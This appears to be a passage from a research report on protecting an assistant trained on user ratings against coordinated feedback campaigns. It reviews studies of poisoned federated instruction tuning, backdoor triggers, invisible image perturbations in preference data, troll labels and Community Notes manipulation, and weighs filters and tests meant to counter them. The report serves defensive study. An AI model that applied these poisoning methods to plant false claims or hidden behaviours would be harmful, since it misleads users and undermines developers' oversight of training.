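The constant μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is compared with others. The algorithm learns a scale of viewpoints from past ratings, on which fᵤ is the user's position and fₙ is the note's. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is the support that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large values. X normally publishes a note only if iₙ is above 0.40.

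Ignoring the penalty, suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, 900 raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and 100 have a viewpoint of −0.5. If the 900 call a note helpful and the 100 don't, the average rating is 0.9, but fₙ = 1 and iₙ = 0.2 predict every rating exactly, so the note stays unpublished. If both sides call it helpful, fₙ is 0, iₙ is 0.7 and X publishes it. Adding 600 more raters to the larger side wouldn't change either result, so a campaign from one side can't succeed just by adding raters.

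A campaign can still imitate agreement between the two sides. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from past ratings, and Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could appear to hold different views while working together. In simulations on X's data, they looked at notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score below the median. Adding fewer than ten ratings pushed up to 10.7% of these notes over the publication threshold.

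Four people who work on Community Notes co-wrote the paper, which tests only the core algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and waits for more ratings before it settles a note's status, and it has added further defences in response to this research. The 10.7% therefore applies to the core algorithm and doesn't show how easily someone could manipulate Community Notes today.

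Hostile raters can also try to keep good notes from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority who deliberately mark down helpful notes. They have an advantage because a note stays hidden unless enough people support it. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, only 7.9% had the status "helpful", while 88.1% still needed more ratings, even though about 60% of all ratings were favourable. Some of the hidden notes had fewer than the five ratings X requires.

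A rule this strict would probably leave most of an assistant's feedback on contested questions unused. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to train on a campaign's claims, but it also delays honest corrections. The single scale of viewpoints is another limitation. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. An assistant's users may disagree about politics, religion and the right length for an answer, and users who agree on one of these may not agree on the others.

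### Too few ratings per person

Community Notes can compare people because many of them rate the same text. By January 2025 it had about 69 ratings per note. An assistant usually writes each answer for one person, and only that person can rate it. To use a similar formula, the developer would have to show the same answers to many people or treat similar answers as one.

Fitting a separate reward function for each person doesn't require people to rate the same answers, but it requires many more ratings from each of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted functions with 15 features for each of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. A casual user may rate only a handful of answers in a year. If that person has compared four pairs that differ in unrelated ways, many sets of 15 weights are consistent with all four choices. Scaling up any of those sets keeps improving the fit, so there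 is no finite best estimate.

The guarantee for the pessimistic median is too weak to be useful with so few ratings. With 15 features (d) and four comparisons per rater (m), √(d/m) is 1.9, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,500 comparisons from each rater. The proof also multiplies this term by a constant of at least four. The bound on lost welfare includes a term of order k√(d/m), where k is the number of raters. With 1,000 raters, reducing that term to 0.1 would take 1.5 billion comparisons from each. These are upper bounds and may be very loose, but they give a developer no assurance that the method would work with ordinary users.

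Using fewer features would reduce the number of ratings needed, but the reward function could then miss what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough in practice. A short list of general qualities such as length and politeness couldn't represent a claim about one company or one invented animal, so a campaign couldn't use those features to plant such a claim, nor could honest users use them to correct one.

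The developer could fit one reward function per group of users, so that each function is based on more ratings. But if it grouped users who gave similar ratings, a campaign might get its own group, which would have as much influence on a median over groups as a group of thousands of honest users. The developer could also start with the population's average reward function and adjust it slightly for each user based on their ratings. Most users' reward functions would then stay close to the average, which the developer would have to calculate from pooled ratings that a campaign could manipulate.

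## Filtering feedback by content and source

Most users rate too few answers for a developer to work out what each of them wants, but the developer can read the answers they rated, which a server in federated learning cannot do. Reading an answer can show that a user approved a plainly false claim, even if the gradient from that rating looks ordinary.

Data-level filtering removes or down-weights individual ratings or accounts before training, based on statistics, behaviour or origin. One kind, semantic filtering, checks what the rated text says, for instance whether an approved answer is true or safe.

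### Robust aggregation against harmful examples

The most direct evidence that defences need to take content into account comes from federated learning. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B, a small open language model, with ten participants who held 500 examples each. Seven participants' examples were ordinary conversations. The other three held harmful requests paired with compliant answers, taken from the public BeaverTails dataset or generated by another language model. The server picked three participants at random in each of 100 rounds.

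The researchers then sent the finished model harmful requests. MD-Judge, a language model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and the table gives the percentage classified as safe. The honest participants' conversations came from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chats.

| Defence | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 66.2 | 66.2 |
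| Plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| Median | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 9.6 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| DnC, which removes outliers along the direction where updates differ most | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 12.1 |
| Residual, which reweights participants | 23.7 | 10.2 |
| Extra training on existing safety data | 44.2 | 34.3 |
| Extra training on data from another model | 84.2 | 83.1 |
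| Extra training on data from the model itself | 72.9 | 72.7 |

None of the six aggregation defences helped much, and none came close to restoring the original level of safety. The best improvement reported in the paper's abstract, 4 percentage points, is slightly too low. Krum gained 5.4 points on MD-Judge in one setting, and DnC gained 15 points on a cruder test that looks for set phrases.

Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest participants and attackers were teaching the model nearly the same thing. Both trained it to answer questions directly and in detail, but the attackers used dangerous questions. When the researchers compared the updates from ten participants, the attackers' updates did not form a separate cluster, and Krum gave two honest participants a weight of zero.

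The test was also unusually hard for robust aggregation. With only three updates per round, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker, and attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds. But Krum and DnC did just as badly in federations of 50 and 100 participants with the same share of attackers, so the small number of participants probably isn't the whole explanation.

In the last three rows of the table, the server averaged the updates as usual and then trained the finished model on 1,000 more examples, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. When another model had written the examples, safety rose to between 82 and 88 regardless of which aggregation rule the server had used.

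Part of this gain is unrelated to the attack. In a test with no attackers and a different set of honest conversations, the same extra training raised the safety score from 43.3 to 74.6 but lowered a helpfulness score from 4.75 to 4.24 out of ten. The server could run this training without identifying the harmful examples because the developer knew in advance how a safe model should behave. A developer doesn't have that knowledge about a false claim that a campaign has just made up.

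### Newer federated tests

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, and got a similar result. With three attackers out of ten, the share of safe answers fell from 75.8% to 14.8%. The best of seven robust aggregation rules, Multi-Krum, raised it to 20.6%.

They also found that the hostile updates are recognisable after all. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on updates labelled harmless or harmful. The probe uses only the direction of an update in the first layer of the network. Reducing the weight of participants that the probe flagged raised safety to 77.1%, and it was still 75.4% when half the participants were hostile. A median can't work with that many hostile participants because it relies on an honest majority, which the probe doesn't need.

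The probe relies on training examples already labeled harmful or harmless, and those examples came from the same datasets as the attack. Tao and colleagues report that a probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, and that it becomes less reliable as training changes the model. It also requires every participant to start from the same random numbers, which is hard to guarantee on other people's devices. A developer that computes all the gradients itself would avoid that last problem, but it could also just train a classifier on the text.

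Robust aggregation does better against some other attacks on language models. *SafeLM* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which a fixed trigger in the input makes the model misbehave. The attack worked 91.3% of the time under plain averaging, 23.4% under Krum and 6.8% under a system that includes a median. Hostile updates may stand out more when they teach the model a fixed trigger than when they teach it to give harmful but fluent answers.

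### Unusual ratings

The simplest data-level filters remove statistically unusual ratings. For example, the developer could compute the current model's loss on each rating and drop the ratings with the highest loss, because these are the ones the model predicts least accurately.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several statistical detectors on poisoned preference data for an image generator, with each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag a fixed share of clean comparisons. Some detectors flagged a smaller share of the poisoned comparisons than of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

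Filtering by loss also has a drawback when there is no attack. Ratings that contradict what the model has learned have high loss, and these include honest corrections of its mistakes. The filter would therefore tend to remove the feedback the developer most needs.

### Comparison with trusted examples

FLTrust, the defence that did best against harmful updates in the 2025 benchmark, compares every update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. An assistant's developer could do the same with ratings by paying experts to judge some answers, computing a gradient from their judgements and ignoring any user's rating that would push the model in the opposite direction.

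This depends on the experts having covered the subject. Their examples might include secure code but nothing about a particular company. An approval of code that skips a security check would then oppose the trusted gradient, and the developer could discard it. A rating about the company would be almost perpendicular to that gradient whether the approved claim was true or false. FLTrust gives almost no weight to perpendicular updates, so it would keep out the false claim but also stop honest users from correcting what the model says about the company. The method appears to be untested on ratings.

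### Features inside the reward model

A developer who trains a separate reward model can examine its internal activity for the reasons behind its scores. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a list of features. The list has 16,384 features, of which only 64 can be active at once, and many of the features correspond to a theme a person can recognise.

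To find the features related to safety, the researchers compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected answers across about 102,000 comparisons. They asked GPT-4o to rate the relevance of the features with the largest differences, and kept the 32 that got top marks. They then gave each comparison the score

$$\frac{\Phi(h^+)}{|T^+|}-\frac{\Phi(h^-)}{|T^-|}$$

where Φ adds up the activity of the safe features in an answer and subtracts that of the unsafe ones, and |T| is the number of tokens in the answer. The plus sign marks the preferred answer. If the preferred answer has a net activity of 20 over 100 tokens and the rejected one has −15 over 50, the score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the rater had chosen the other answer, it would be −0.5.

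The filter deletes the comparisons with the lowest scores. The table shows how accurate reward models were on the safety part of a standard test after being retrained with 4% of the data removed.

| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Removed at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Removed by the reward model's own scores | 92.8 | 94.5 |
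| Removed by safety features | 94.2 | 96.5 |

Filtering by the reward model's overall scores was no better than deleting comparisons at random, so the individual features do seem to help. The gain from using them is small, and it shrank when the researchers removed 10% of the data. They were cleaning ordinary public datasets, which is a different task from finding ratings an attacker has planted.

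The features can also be hard to interpret. The top-ranked feature was more active in preferred answers, so the method treats it as a sign of safety, but GPT-4o described it as representing harmful or discriminatory content. Perhaps safe answers often name the harm they refuse to help with.

If the reward model learned from the same ratings that the developer wants to filter, a campaign that had already changed the model could distort its features too. Attackers with access to the labels can also use the scores. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 0.5% of comparisons with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%.

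### Model judges

A semantic filter can use a separate language model to judge whether an approved answer is true and safe, and drop the rating if it isn't. This works particularly well for code, because the model, or even an ordinary program, can detect code that skips a certificate check without any information about who approved it. The result is therefore the same whether 600 accounts belong to one person or to 600 people.

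As a judge, GPT-4o gave the same safety rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time on 500 randomly chosen features, according to Shi and colleagues. Checking a claim about yesterday's financial news is harder than rating a feature's relevance to safety, because the judge would have to search for reliable sources, and a campaign may be spreading the same claim on the web.

More mistakes are acceptable in a filter than in a system that suspends accounts. Suppose a filter rejects 99% of a campaign's ratings and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. If 10 million ratings include 100 from the campaign, the filter removes 99 of those and about 100,000 honest ones. Only about one rejected rating in a thousand comes from the campaign, so a rejection alone doesn't justify suspending the person who gave the rating. But the developer loses only 1% of its honest feedback, which matters little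 unless the mistakes are concentrated on one subject.

The judge also has to be independent of the feedback. If the developer uses the assistant itself as the judge, a successful campaign could make the filter accept the claim it was supposed to block. Using a model that has never learned from user ratings would avoid this.

### Answers dictated by the prompt

Hillel and colleagues' attack relied on prompts that told the model to give a false answer about half the time. A rating of such an answer provides little evidence about what the user wants, because the answer came from the prompt. The developer could exclude these ratings from training without deciding whether the answers are true.

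The developer could find answers that result from a user's instructions by comparing each answer's probability given the full prompt with its probability given only the underlying question. If a false answer has a probability of 0.5 with the full prompt and 0.001 with the question alone, the instructions made it 500 times more likely.

This would work for invented animals and breaking news, where a judge has nothing to check the answer against. It also targets the contrived prompts the attack depends on.

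Many honest prompts also dictate the answer. A user who asks for a translation or a summary supplies most of the content, but may have a useful opinion about how well the model handled it. Removing all these ratings would discard that feedback. The developer could instead keep the rating but exclude words that came from the prompt when computing the gradient, although that wouldn't work for a translation. Neither version appears to have been tested as a defence against a feedback campaign.

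### Trust scores for users

An account's other ratings may help when a single rating is ambiguous. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a small classifier that learns from users which messages are safe. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls.

The researchers first trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. A second removes everything from users who disagree too often, and a third does both. A softer version gives each label a score of

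$$\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$$

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label and g is the average of f over the user's other labels. With α at 0.5, a label with an f of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the first and remove the second.

The table gives the classifier's error rate. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe.

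| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true identities | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by both user and label worked well against ordinary trolls and did almost no harm when there were none. Against gaslight trolls, the classifier did worse with any of the four filters than with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind. A campaign on a subject that no honest user has rated would create the same situation.

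The researchers also tried their approach on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. The soft score was better at finding bad messages than a filter that looked at each message separately. But the bad messages in this test were rude or nonsensical, and members of a coordinated campaign may write polite ones.

Trust scores work best against people who misbehave often. An account that has rated only one answer provides little evidence for a score, and a high score may protect someone who rates honestly on every subject except one.

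### Poisoned data that looks correct

A filter that reads the data can fail if the data looks correct to a reader. Jian and Yang (2026) demonstrated this in *DPOison-VL* with models that answer questions about images. They left every prompt, answer and preference correct and changed only the images, by amounts too small for people to notice. In one task, they tried to make the trained model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising Biden. Across their experiments, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, and the model mostly kept its general abilities.

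These attackers had much more control than a person who rates a chatbot. They supplied complete comparisons, including both answers, and used their knowledge of the model's initial weights to calculate the changes to the images. Jian and Yang report that the attack transfers to other models to some extent, so keeping the weights secret might not be enough. Text is harder to alter invisibly than an image, but many assistants accept images, and a developer could reasonably hold ratings on uploaded images to a stricter standard.

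A campaign may also have a similar effect without any technical trick. If its members approve only accurate answers that favour one side of an argument, each rating will pass a check for accuracy, but the model may still become one-sided.

### Whose judgement counts

Semantic filtering lets the developer influence which opinions reach the model. On political or religious questions there is often no fact to check, so a judge that rejects some answers is enforcing a view. Even a filter that ignores content can change the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data. This flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

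Ghafouri and colleagues' argument also partly supports filtering. They cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having a real opinion, or made one up on the spot in response to the wording. If some ratings don't express a preference, counting them all isn't neutral either. However, their results don't establish that the remaining annotators were right, and people with sincere views can still answer inconsistently.

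Developers already make many judgements of this kind when they write instructions for an assistant or for the people they pay to rate its answers. A filter is different because users may believe their ratings count when the developer has silently discarded them. The developer could publish its reasons for discarding ratings and let outsiders examine an anonymized sample.

It would also help to limit semantic filters to claims that someone can check, such as whether code is secure or whether a company has gone bankrupt, and to leave opinions to an aggregation rule. This division won't settle every case, because people also disagree about which questions have a factual answer. But it would keep the filter out of most disputes in which the developer has no better claim to be right than its users.

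### Testing the retrained model

A developer can also test the retrained model for unintended changes before releasing it. To do this, the developer doesn't need to know which ratings were bad or how many accounts submitted them. Ye and colleagues likewise recommend their extra safety training as a final step before release.

General tests are not enough to detect poisoning. When Shi and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the smaller reward model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, but accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. A safety test would have caught this, but it might not catch a false claim about a company. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), attackers in a federated system taught a model to refuse requests about chosen topics. Refusals increased as the hostile share rose from 1% to 20%, but the paper reports a decline in general helpfulness and safety only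 at 20%. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews earlier attacks on preference data and warns that they can cause hidden behaviours that standard evaluations miss.

The developer can use the feedback to decide what to test, because any subject that a campaign targeted must appear somewhere in the ratings. The developer could group the rated prompts by subject, write plain questions about each one, and put them to both the old and the new model. It would then need to examine only the answers that changed. Small groups deserve as much attention as large ones, because 100 ratings may be enough to affect a subject that few people ask about.

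The questions should call for open-ended answers, and the developer should ask each one several times. In Hillel and colleagues' largest attack, the falsehoods appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. At that rate, a developer would have a 16% chance of seeing the problem by asking an affected question once and a 97% chance by asking it 20 times.

To find out whether user feedback caused a change, the developer could train a second version without the feedback and compare the two. This would require an extra training run, but it would separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of everything else in an update.

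If the tests find a planted claim, the developer has an advantage over the people who planted it, because the developer can write the correct answer directly into the training data. In their control experiment, Hillel and colleagues reliably taught the model falsehoods this way, and there is no obvious reason corrections would work less well.

Rollback is the last resort when the tests miss something. It worked for GPT-4o, whose flattery was obvious within days, but a false claim about an obscure subject could go unnoticed for months. By then, a rollback would undo months of other improvements, and the next training run could bring the claim back if the ratings that favored it had not been removed. The developer therefore needs to keep old versions of the model and a record of the ratings used to train each one, which partly conflicts with deleting users' data promptly.

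The tests also have to fit between releases. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for an automatic comparison but very little for people to read the answers.

### Defences against three kinds of campaigner

The following table compares the defences against one person who gives many ratings, one person with many accounts, and many real people acting together. "Untested" marks a judgement based on how the defence works, not on a direct experiment. The tested entries come from experiments on other systems, none of which was a large assistant that learns from ratings.

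| Campaigner | Account limits | Robust aggregation over accounts | Filtering by content and source | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account, many ratings | A cap should reduce the attack to one account's share. Limits on data per device worked in federated learning | Should work if enough honest accounts rated the subject. Untested on ratings | Trust scores reduced errors in a small text classifier, but failed against gaslight trolls | Should reveal the change if the questions cover the subject. Untested |
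| One person, many accounts | A cap fails, but identity checks raise the cost. Researchers have estimated that cost only for a leaderboard | Fails once the accounts outnumber honest raters on the subject. Multi-Krum failed on images with over a third hostile | Judging content should work equally well for any number of accounts, but trust scores have little history to use. Untested | Should work as well as against one account. Untested |
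| Many real people | No effect if each person rates only a few answers. Untested | Fails if they are the majority on the subject, and otherwise may silence a sincere minority. Untested | May remove false or unsafe claims, but has no neutral way to judge opinions. Untested | Should reveal the change, but can't settle whether a shift in opinion is harmful. Untested |
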